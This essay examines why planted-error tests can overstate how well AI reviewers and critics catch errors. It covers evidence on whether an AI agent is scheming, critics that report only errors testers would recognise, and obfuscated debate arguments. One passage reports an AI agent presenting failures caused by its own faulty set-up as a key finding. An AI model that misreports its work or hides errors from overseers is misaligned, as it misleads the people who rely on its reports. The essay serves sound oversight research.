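This share is larger than *u* whenever the reviewer is better at catching covered kinds of error than uncovered ones. The review was still well worth doing because it removed seven out of eight errors, including some of uncovered kinds. But training the reviewer on planted errors would soon bring little improvement. If the catch rate on covered kinds rose from 95% to 99%, the number of remaining errors would fall from 125 to 89, and 80 of those 89 would be of uncovered kinds.

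Training the agent on the reviewer's verdicts can repeat the effect. Suppose the agent learns to avoid whatever the reviewer reports, and its next 1,000 errors have the same mix as those that survived the first review. The reviewer would now catch only 47% of them, and 97% of the errors it missed would be of uncovered kinds. The reviewer would still score 95% on the old planted test, because the errors in that test have not changed.

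These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Training could also make the agent more careful, which would reduce errors of every kind. Still, the arithmetic shows that a reviewer's score on planted errors can stay the same while its catch rate on an agent's actual errors falls by almost half.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Some errors are shared by several papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. If the papers were independent, they would together be strong evidence. But they may all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is unreliable.

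A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, we think the new agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test, which the agent passed. If the shared theory is right, an innocent agent always passes and a scheming one passes 25% of the time. If the theory is wrong, which has a 10% chance, the tests detect nothing and every agent passes. A scheming agent's chance of passing a single test is therefore

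0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325

Each paper can state this figure correctly, together with its doubts about the theory. A reader who treats the papers as independent then multiplies:

0.325¹⁰ ≈ 0.000013

This makes the probability of scheming about 1 in 76,000. But the theory is either right for all ten tests or wrong for all ten, so a scheming agent's chance of passing them all is really

0.9 × 0.25¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

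The probability of scheming is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 1 in 11. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not change this probability.

A reviewer who examined each paper separately could catch every error in all ten and still accept the wrong conclusion. A tester can plant some mistakes of this sort if the tester knows how the papers are linked, for example by writing a summary that counts two analyses of the same data as independent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that other links may be unknown, and that papers can depend on each other as a group even if no two of them are correlated. If you flip two coins and write down whether they match, knowing one of the three results tells you nothing about either of the others, but any two determine the third. Someone who checked the papers in pairs would miss a link like this.

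The same problem affects panels of AI reviewers. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, each of the eleven systems caught between 30% and 71%. If they had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all eleven would have been about 0.015. The actual number was seven. This is partly because some errors are harder than others for any reviewer, but a user who treated the eleven approvals as independent evidence would have been far too confident.

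### A critic that reports what the tester would recognise

The reviewers discussed so far missed errors because they did not notice them. A test with planted errors could also give a high score to a reviewer that notices an error but does not report it. This reasoning comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which discusses how to train an AI system to report what it knows.

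"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, then carries out a plan that leads to a good picture. Some plans lead to a good picture because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict the picture correctly, the system must account for the tampering or the swap, so in some sense it knows about them.

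The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One translates the system's knowledge into human terms, while the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. Their answers differ only in cases where the video would fool a person, and the training includes none of those.

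Christiano and colleagues do not discuss tests with planted errors, so applying their reasoning to critics is only an analogy. Two critics could have the same knowledge, with one reporting every error it knows of and the other reporting only those the tester would recognise as errors. Because the tester recognises every planted error, both critics would have the same catch rate on any planted test, however large. For example, if a paper contains ten planted errors and five real ones that the tester would not recognise, and both critics know of nine planted errors and four real ones, both would report the nine planted errors but only the first would report the four real ones.

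| | Reports every known error | Reports what the tester would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other real errors reported | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| False alarms, as the tester counts them | 4 | 0 |

The more useful critic scores worse, because the tester counts the four extra errors it found as false alarms. Developers who trained a critic on these scores would reward it for not reporting such errors. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which any mistake in the human answers favours the reporter that copies human beliefs.

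The analogy does not show that real critics behave like the second one. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, and they say it is not obvious which reporter the training would produce. The predictor in the vault must also recognize the tampering to do its job, whereas a critic that fails to report an error may not have recognized it. The second critic could also leave out errors without intending to conceal them, because training on errors that people had labelled might teach it only what people call an error.

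Christiano and colleagues also consider a remedy that closely resembles planting errors. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then supplies the correct answer. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The remedy would catch a reporter that copies the observer's beliefs, because its answer would be wrong. But a reporter that checked for all 100 weaknesses would pass, and it could still fail to report an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human understands. Similarly, well-hidden planted errors can test a critic on any error the testers could think of, including many they would not notice as readers, but not on errors they could not think of.

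### Recognising an error is easier than thinking of it

People can recognise many errors that they could not have planted. Gelman had not thought of the hot-hand bias, but he could check it in minutes once Miller explained it. A strong critic might likewise show its testers errors that are new to them, and they could confirm each one. Even a critic that reported only errors its testers would recognise would report these, as long as it included errors they would recognise after an explanation.

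In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem without AI in about a day or less. Many of the experts adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for instance by moving it from five dimensions to four. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess, so a program could grade them.

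OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web access, got 49 of the 50 right. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first, but when Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. The experts could not have planted these errors because they did not know about them, but they could confirm them once they had a reason to look. Astra had not written a critique, and the experts rechecked their work only because its number differed from theirs.

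Expert-written tests may contain many such errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 physics questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam for which the grader had rejected an AI model's answer. It attributed the rejection to an error in the test in 86 cases, by the grader in 4 and by the model in 8. It also found errors in 30 of a separate set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter.

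This is good evidence that a model can help experts find errors they had missed, but the method finds errors only where the model and the experts disagree. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have matched the key and nobody would have looked again. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The problems were also well suited to checking. Chandra and colleagues note that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. An expert can settle a dispute about a number by recalculating it, but there is no such procedure for the disputes that flawed framings cause, which are about whether the question was worth asking.

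Recognition also depends on an explanation that a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues consider giving people AI assistants that do scientific research and explain what they find, but they see a way this remedy could fail too. A model can learn to predict how proteins fold by adjusting its weights to fit the data, but training another model to explain why a protein folds in a particular way might take far more computing power. Similarly, a critic could learn to tell sound work from unsound work even if training one to explain the difference would take more computing power than anyone could provide.

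Finally, people can be wrong when they think they recognise an error. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques can mislead readers by describing bugs that do not exist. As the work gets harder, a human judge has to rely more on how convincing the critique sounds.

### Errors that nobody can locate

A critic may know that a conclusion is false without being able to show where the argument goes wrong. This problem appeared in research on AI debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge and narrow their dispute until it concerns something the judge can check. For example, a dispute about a large change to a computer program might narrow to which version of a library the company is running.

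Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried debate with people in all the roles, using physics problems. They found that a debater defending a wrong answer could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which only a few steps are false and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

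A debater needs no special knowledge to construct such an argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes that claim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, but the debater does not know which.

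Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are very hard to find. A standard test proves that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number *X*, and splits the argument into two claims, that there is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one to attack, for any *X*, could use that ability to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. They consider the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

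Checking steps at random helps little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it. The other 95% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in a sound argument.

Recognition is less useful against obfuscated arguments, because a critic that can say only that something is wrong gives people no specific error to recognise. Barnes and Christiano suggest that even human experts may commonly have this difficulty. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer, with good reason, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may rest on years of experience with similar problems.

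Planted tests leave these cases out because the tester always knows where the error is. Some scoring rules, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues used, also give no credit to a critic that cannot point to the faulty passage.

Barnes and Christiano present examples of obfuscated arguments but do not measure how often they defeat a competent opponent. Their debaters were trying to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues assume that AI researchers do not try to mislead, so obfuscated arguments would have to arise in their work by accident. That could happen if training rewards long arguments that people find no fault with.

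### Shifting the burden of proof

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to find the false step. One AI system, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

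If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of its claims. The prover cannot locate the flaw either, so it cannot reliably identify a wrong probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation.

The drawback is that the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step is 99.99% likely to be true, the conclusion is 90% likely. If each is 99.9% likely, it is only 37% likely. The estimator's probabilities would have to be implausibly precise to tell these cases apart. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly. The method does not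 need stability to reject bad arguments. A programmer could provide a stable argument by supplying many separate tests of a program, so that doubts about any single test matter little.

An early version of the paper itself had a conceptual error. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the mistake and changed the definition to use the overall probability of each claim. This is another error that experts could recognise but had presumably not thought of when they wrote the paper.

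The result is a theorem about an idealised debate, and it depends on people judging the smallest claims correctly. Irving, a co-author, also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which argues that existing methods of this kind do not adequately handle evidence with hidden links, such as the ten papers that share a theory. The method also aims to do less than review does. A win for the estimator shows that an argument does not deserve trust, but it does not show the author what to fix.

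### When a model does the recognising

As AI writes more research, people will probably leave more of the checking to models. Those models must recognise which of two pieces of work is better, or whether a critique is right, and there is evidence that models favour their own work.

More capable models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

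In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. An earlier round of these tests included a mistake that a judge with this bias might let through. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The people at Epoch recognised that the set-up was at fault, but Astra drew the wrong conclusion from the same information.

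A model could prefer its own paper for its style and still list the paper's faults accurately. But if a test plants errors only in papers written by humans, a critic could score well on it and still be too lenient with papers it wrote itself.

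## Tests and estimates that reach further

Testers can go beyond the usual list of errors by getting others from sources such as experts, later discoveries or AI systems. They can also study what reviewers found to estimate how much those reviewers missed.

### Errors from people who know more

Nobody today can plant an error in work that only a future AI system will understand. Bowkis and colleagues, who expect people to miss errors in AI-written safety research, propose testing reviewers on work that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. The non-expert represents today's researchers, and the expert supplies the correct answers. A tester can then measure how well the non-expert reviews the work, and whether a method such as AI debate helps.

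*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five sets of questions with long solutions for such tests, and experts wrote or checked the errors in those solutions. On most of the sets, leading models of the time already matched or beat the paper's cautious estimates of expert performance, so only weaker models or people could act as the non-expert. The experts' verdicts were also less firm than the plan requires. Annotators agreed more on some sets than on others, and in two sets it was hard to say where a solution went wrong even with the correct and flawed answers side by side.

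In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in the non-expert's position. They recruited 192 participants online and gave them specialist questions that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually right, and they could question it before choosing an answer. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which helped on questions the model had got wrong but did not improve overall accuracy.

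In a second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching the web, and half received the model's guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

These results show why accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer. Someone who accepted every answer from this model would be right 75% of the time and catch none of its errors. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that some of the benefit probably came from people who happened to have knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models gain knowledge. The researchers tested only simple aids and an old model, so their results provide little evidence about debate.

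A test like this assumes that the gap between a non-expert and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a much more capable AI system. The resemblance is imperfect because an expert can usually teach a non-expert the missing ideas. A tester could partly check this assumption by repeating the test across several gaps, for example with school pupils, students and researchers. If an aid helped at every step, there would be more reason to expect it to help at the next one.

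The same arrangement could directly test the inferences drawn from planted errors, by having non-experts and experts each plant errors in the same papers. If a reviewer caught 80% of the non-experts' errors but 50% of the experts', the difference would show how much a score can mislead when the testers don't fully understand the work.

### Kinds of error kept out of training

A tester can also keep some known kinds of error out of a critic's training and then use them to test it. The critic's catch rate on these errors is an estimate of *b*, the catch rate on uncovered kinds. In the earlier example, a reviewer caught 90% of covered errors and the uncovered share was 20%. If the reviewer also caught 60% of the withheld kinds, and uncovered kinds were equally hard, the true catch rate would be about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%.

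One experiment of this type had encouraging results. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a small language model's internal signals during a task to score whether each step is right. The researchers measured how often the detector scored a correct step above a wrong one. Leaving one type of error out of the training data lowered this figure by at most 2.5 percentage points, and leaving out two types lowered it by at most 3.2.

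In another part of the same study, changing the surrounding text hurt detectors' performance more. Kim and colleagues made a test set in which the wrong steps followed from an earlier mistake and the correct steps contradicted it. Simpler detectors, which used only the model's internal representation of the text, did no better than guessing and sometimes worse, because they had learned to recognise steps that fit what came before. In a work with a flawed framing, the later steps also fit an early mistake, so a critic could do well on withheld kinds of error and still miss the flawed framing.

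Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, withheld a larger share of the error types from training. Their system, SEEED, sorts chatbots' faulty replies by type of error, and has to group replies even when it has never seen their type. The table gives its accuracy on three collections of conversations, where guessing would give roughly 10%.

| Collection | Trained types, a quarter withheld | Withheld types | Trained types, half withheld | Withheld types |
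|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI | 41% | 34% | 48% | 22% |
| ABCEval | 46% | 68% | 67% | 62% |
| Soda-Eval | 41% | 39% | 49% | 30% |

Accuracy was usually lower on withheld types, but it was much higher in ABCEval with a quarter of the types withheld. The result depends heavily on which types the tester leaves out, so a single split can mislead. These figures also measure how well the system sorts errors, not whether it would notice them.

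It also seems to matter whether critics are trained on natural or artificial errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained critics to spot places where a model misquotes a table. A critic trained on artificial errors improved on the same model or the same set of questions, but got worse on financial questions and on a different type of model. Another critic, trained on one model's real mistakes on one set of questions, improved in every setting. Its overall F1 score was 78%, compared with 70% for the untrained model.

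Withholding has two limits, however the kinds of error are split. A large language model has already been trained on text about most known kinds, so a tester can withhold them only from its later training. The list also includes only kinds that somebody has noticed. Those that nobody has noticed are probably harder to catch, so the 84% above is probably too high.

### Errors discovered later

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research completed after their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. A reviewer that finds an error first reported after its cutoff cannot be repeating a report from its training data.

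Most such errors are new examples of old kinds. If a model's training data ends in January and a journal retracts a paper in March because of a false lemma, the model has not read about that lemma, but it has read about many other false lemmas. Testing whether a model can find an undescribed kind of error requires training data that ends before anyone described that kind. A model with data up to 2014 would work for the hot-hand bias. A tester could try one with data up to 1913 on Berkson's bias, which was described in 1946.

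Researchers have built models with cutoffs that old. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained only on historical text. Later knowledge can still leak into such a model, for instance through a modern preface in a scanned book, so its developers tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They asked it about each event, and correct answers about events after the cutoff indicate a leak. They also measured how much probability the model assigns to a description of each event with its date. The questions alone can miss leaks, because a model may have been trained on text about an event without being able to recall it.

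In the improbability test, higher improbability for years after the cutoff is not enough to establish that the cutoff works. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Its developers took year-by-year histories compiled after the cutoff and measured how improbable each year's account was under the model. Later years were more improbable, as they should be, but models without that cutoff showed a similar rise, including one trained on a collection that contained the test history itself.

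An easier approach is to instruct a modern model to ignore what it learned after a given date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies such prompts, including one that tells the model to set aside later facts even if they "seem obvious or intuitive". An instruction does not remove anything from the model's weights, so if the model then reported the hot-hand bias, a tester could not tell whether it had found the error or remembered it.

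These three studies test the cutoff itself, not skill at finding errors. A model restricted to text from before 1913 has far less to learn from than a modern one, and if it missed Berkson's bias, it might just be bad at statistics. Modern models are better reviewers, but their recent cutoffs leave little time for new discoveries after them. An error that surfaces within a year is probably easier to find than one that takes thirty years to surface.

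A tester could avoid leaks altogether by having a reviewer examine today's papers, storing the reviews, and scoring them in ten years against the errors people have found by then. The result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use that reviewer, but it would show whether high scores on planted errors had predicted success at finding the errors discovered later. That might help people interpret the scores of the reviewer's successors. The answer key would still omit any errors that nobody had found.

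### Errors invented by AI systems

AI systems can invent errors for other systems to find, as they did for Xi and colleagues. Some models occasionally refused to write false science, so testers choosing a model to invent errors also have to consider whether it will comply.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a game between two copies of a small language model. One copy, the generator, changes a correct step in the solution to a mathematics problem so that it is wrong. The other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. The generator wins if the critic accepts the wrong step; otherwise the critic wins. Each copy then trains on the results, so the errors become subtler as the critic improves.

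To confirm that an altered step in the game is really wrong, another model tries several times to finish the problem from the original step and from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. No human has to judge the step, although one that is true but misleading could also count as an error.

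After two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people had marked the errors, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on another human-marked collection. The practice therefore helped with errors from outside the game.

However, the generator began each alteration by picking one of five predefined types of error, so the game produced subtler versions of known kinds. A tester could easily drop the list, but replacing the check would be much harder, because it works only for problems with definite final answers. No equivalent check exists for a paper that addresses the wrong question. Two copies of one model may also have the same blind spots, and the critic could then win every round even if there are errors that neither copy can generate or detect.

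Bowkis and colleagues propose a broader contest. One team has an AI agent hide errors across a collection of research papers, and the other searches for them with AI assistance. The errors could include faults in how papers depend on each other, which most planted tests leave out. A very capable agent might also think of errors that the human testers would not, and the testers could confirm these if they could follow the agent's explanation. Otherwise they would have to trust the agent, and the answer key would be no more reliable than the agent itself.

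### Estimating the total from two reviewers

The number of errors in a paper can sometimes be estimated without planting any. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. A found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If the errors B found are typical, A also found two-thirds of all the errors, so the total is 20 ÷ (2/3), or 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so five remain. The errors B found serve the same purpose as planted ones, but have the advantage of occurring naturally.

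Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the general argument, which the mathematician George Pólya proposed in 1975. Let *N* be the unknown total, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that A and B catch any given error. A finds about *pN* errors and B about *qN*. If the two work independently, they share about *pqN*. Then

(A's errors × B's errors) ÷ shared errors ≈ (*pN* × *qN*) ÷ *pqN* = *N*

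In the example, this is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, the statisticians Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to count events such as births and deaths. If the reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer.

Klazar proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows. With only 30 errors and these catch rates, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about four in either direction.

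If the paper also contained 20 errors that neither reviewer could see, both lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 30, but the paper would contain 50 errors. The reviewers would believe that five remained when 25 did. An error that both are certain to miss doesn't change any of the three numbers in the formula, so counting more carefully can't reveal it.

The estimate can be too low even when every error has some chance of being caught. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are easy, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any one of them. The other 30 are hard, with a 10% chance each. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy errors and 3 hard ones, and they share 16.2 easy errors and 0.3 hard ones. The estimate is 21 × 21 ÷ 16.5, or about 27, roughly half the true number.

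In general, if *p* and *q* vary from error to error and have averages *p̄* and *q̄*, the estimate comes to about

*N* × *p̄q̄* ÷ (*p̄q̄* + covariance of *p* and *q*)

The covariance is positive when the errors that are easy for one reviewer to find are also easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low. It can be negative if the reviewers have different specialties, such as statistics and medicine, and the estimate is then too high.

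Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, describes a similar trap for a single reader. If a proofreader has a 90% chance of catching each misprint at each reading, four readings should leave 1 in 10,000. Tierney let the chance vary between misprints while keeping the average at 90%, and four readings left 22 times as many. (The paper gives the standard deviation of this chance as 0.05, but the parameters in its table imply about 0.10. With 0.05, the factor would be about 3.)

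Tierney suggests grouping errors that are about equally hard to catch. In the example above, estimating the easy and hard errors separately would give the correct totals of 20 and 30 if the counts matched their averages exactly. But the hard errors that both reviewers catch average only 0.3 per paper, so for most papers there would be none and the formula would give no answer.

Software engineers have used this method since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that it tends to undercount defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute the undercount to assumptions that software does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. Planted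 errors could supply such a correction for papers, because their total is known. A tester would apply the method to the planted errors and measure how far the estimate falls below that total. The correction would be dependable only for errors like the planted ones.

### Several AI reviewers are not several opinions

AI reviewers often share errors, so their overlap can be especially misleading. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the panel is worth about

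*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 between ten judges, worth 3.5 independent ones.

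Adding more judges of the same type would not help much, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/*ρ*. That limit is about 2.6 for the first panel and 4.9 for the second. These judges classified or compared short texts, so the exact figures may not apply to reviews of papers.

A user who applied the two-reviewer formula to different pairs of reviewers could get quite different totals for the same paper, because some pairs agree more than others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. Zubeldia and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of AI reviewers about which planted errors they caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean identical catches.

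### How common are the other kinds?

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing, including an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. In terms of errors, it is

chance that the next error is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ errors seen

Suppose researchers collect 200 natural errors and find eight kinds that occur only once. The chance that the next error will be a new kind is about 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. If testers then planted every kind in the collection, 4% would be an estimate of the uncovered share, *u*, which a planted test cannot measure.

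*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when testing has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input to a program exposes one. A first error would be something new, so it cannot be more likely than a new observation of any sort.

For papers, the answer depends on how someone sorts the errors. With narrow categories, many kinds will occur only once and *u* will look large, but if the categories are as broad as "error in assumptions", there may be none that occur only once, and the estimate will be zero. The collection also has to be a fair sample of natural errors, but it can include only those that somebody found. The 4% therefore covers only new kinds that the same search methods would eventually find.

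In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak proposes using planted errors to correct for the natural errors that AI reviewers miss. An AI reviewer, or several together, would look for natural errors in real papers. Someone would sort these into types and divide each count by the reviewer's catch rate for planted errors of that type. If the reviewer catches only 10% of planted errors of some type, the papers probably contain about ten times as many natural errors of that type as it found. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false negative rate, but the example works only with the inverse of the catch rate.) The invented figures below show how this correction changes the counts.

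| Type of error | Natural errors found | Catch rate on planted errors | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| Missing controls | 5 | 10% | 50 |
| Unreported measures | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

Wrong numbers make up 90% of the errors found, but missing controls are actually just as common. A user could put these proportions into the coverage formula to better estimate the true catch rate.

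The method fails in the last row, where the catch rate is zero. The reviewer finds none of these errors whether the papers contain five or five thousand, so the estimate is 0 ÷ 0, which has no definite value. Litvak acknowledges that the proposal probably won't work yet for this reason, since every system in his test missed the same seven planted omissions. Estimates are almost as unreliable when the catch rate is just above zero. At 2%, finding one error implies a total of 50, and finding two implies 100.

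The method also multiplies false alarms. If three of the five reported missing controls were false alarms, the estimate of 50 should be 20. The method also assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to catch, which was far from true for the small models that Wu and colleagues trained on arithmetic. The table leaves out any type of error that the tester did not list.

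### A guarantee for unknown categories

Under certain conditions, a program can detect members of categories it has never seen, with a guarantee on how many it will catch. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, give the example of a program that identifies insects in samples of river water. Some samples contain species that were not in its training data, and the program should flag most insects of these species for a scientist instead of misnaming them.

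The method starts with two collections of insects, one with only known species and the other an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown species. An anomaly detector scores how unusual each insect looks, and the method must set the score above which to raise an alarm.

Suppose that, at some threshold, 12% of the known collection and 20% of the mixture set off the alarm, and that 10% of the mixture is unknown species. Then 1,000 insects from the mixture include 900 known ones, and 12% of those, or 108, set off the alarm. There are 200 alarms in total, so the other 92 come from the 100 unknown insects, and the detection rate for unknown insects is 92%.

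But if 20% of the mixture is unknown, the same observations imply 96 alarms from 800 known insects and 104 from 200 unknown ones, a detection rate of only 52%. The scores are equally consistent with both cases.

Somebody must therefore know in advance what fraction of the mixture belongs to unknown categories, or at least an upper limit on that fraction. With an upper limit, Liu and colleagues can still guarantee the detection rate, as long as unknown items tend to score at least as high as known ones, but there are more false alarms. In their experiments, overstating the fraction by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. They had no way to estimate from the data an upper limit that was guaranteed to be high enough.

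The guarantee also assumes that unknown items in future samples come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change, so it does not cover an opponent who adapts to the detector. The method needs a lot of data, particularly when unknown items are rare. With a target detection rate of 95%, the theorem requires about 315,000 items in each collection for 95% confidence of detecting at least 90% of unknown items if the unknown fraction is 10%, and about 35 million if it is 1%. In practice, far fewer were often enough. In five of eight data sets, with between about 1,500 and 14,000 items, the detection rate came close to the 95% target.

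In the case of errors, the insects would be passages of text or reports of mistakes, and the unknown species would be kinds of error that nobody has described. The tester would then need an upper limit on how common those kinds are, which is much the same as the missing figure *u*. A scientist can get a reasonable limit by carefully examining a sample of insects, but someone who inspects a sample of papers may overlook the errors they are trying to count.

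Even with a detector that gave scores at random, the method could achieve its guaranteed 95% detection rate by flagging 95% of everything. The guarantee is useful only if the unknown items look unusual, and a paper with a flawed framing may look normal, especially if the rest of its field shares the framing.

### Which method helps with which problem

The table compares how far each method reaches. "Beyond people" means work that no human can fully check.

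| Method | Flawed framings | Omissions | Undescribed kinds | Beyond people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from experts | If experts agree | If experts know what is missing | New to the reviewer only | By analogy |
| Withheld kinds | If already listed | If already listed | By analogy | No |
| Later discoveries | Once the field agrees | If someone later notices | Yes, at the cutoff date | No |
| AI-invented errors | If people can confirm them | If people can confirm them | If people can confirm them | If people trust the inventor |
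| Two-reviewer estimate | If reviewers can see them | If reviewers can see them | If reviewers can see them | Only the visible errors |
| Reweighting by type | If planted and sometimes caught | If planted and sometimes caught | No | No |
| Unknown-category detection | If they look unusual | If the gap looks unusual | With a limit on their share | With a limit on their share |

Errors discovered later are the best evidence about undescribed kinds of error, because they are real errors that people had failed to describe. Later discoveries can also help test framings, since a dispute that experts could not settle at the time may look clear twenty years later. The other tests of framings depend on what people can agree about today.

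To test how well people review work they can't understand, a tester could have an AI system hide errors in work that experts do understand. Non-experts would review the work with AI help, and the experts would confirm the answers. The tester could then compare the two groups' verdicts to see how often an AI system's explanation persuades people that there is an error where there is none.
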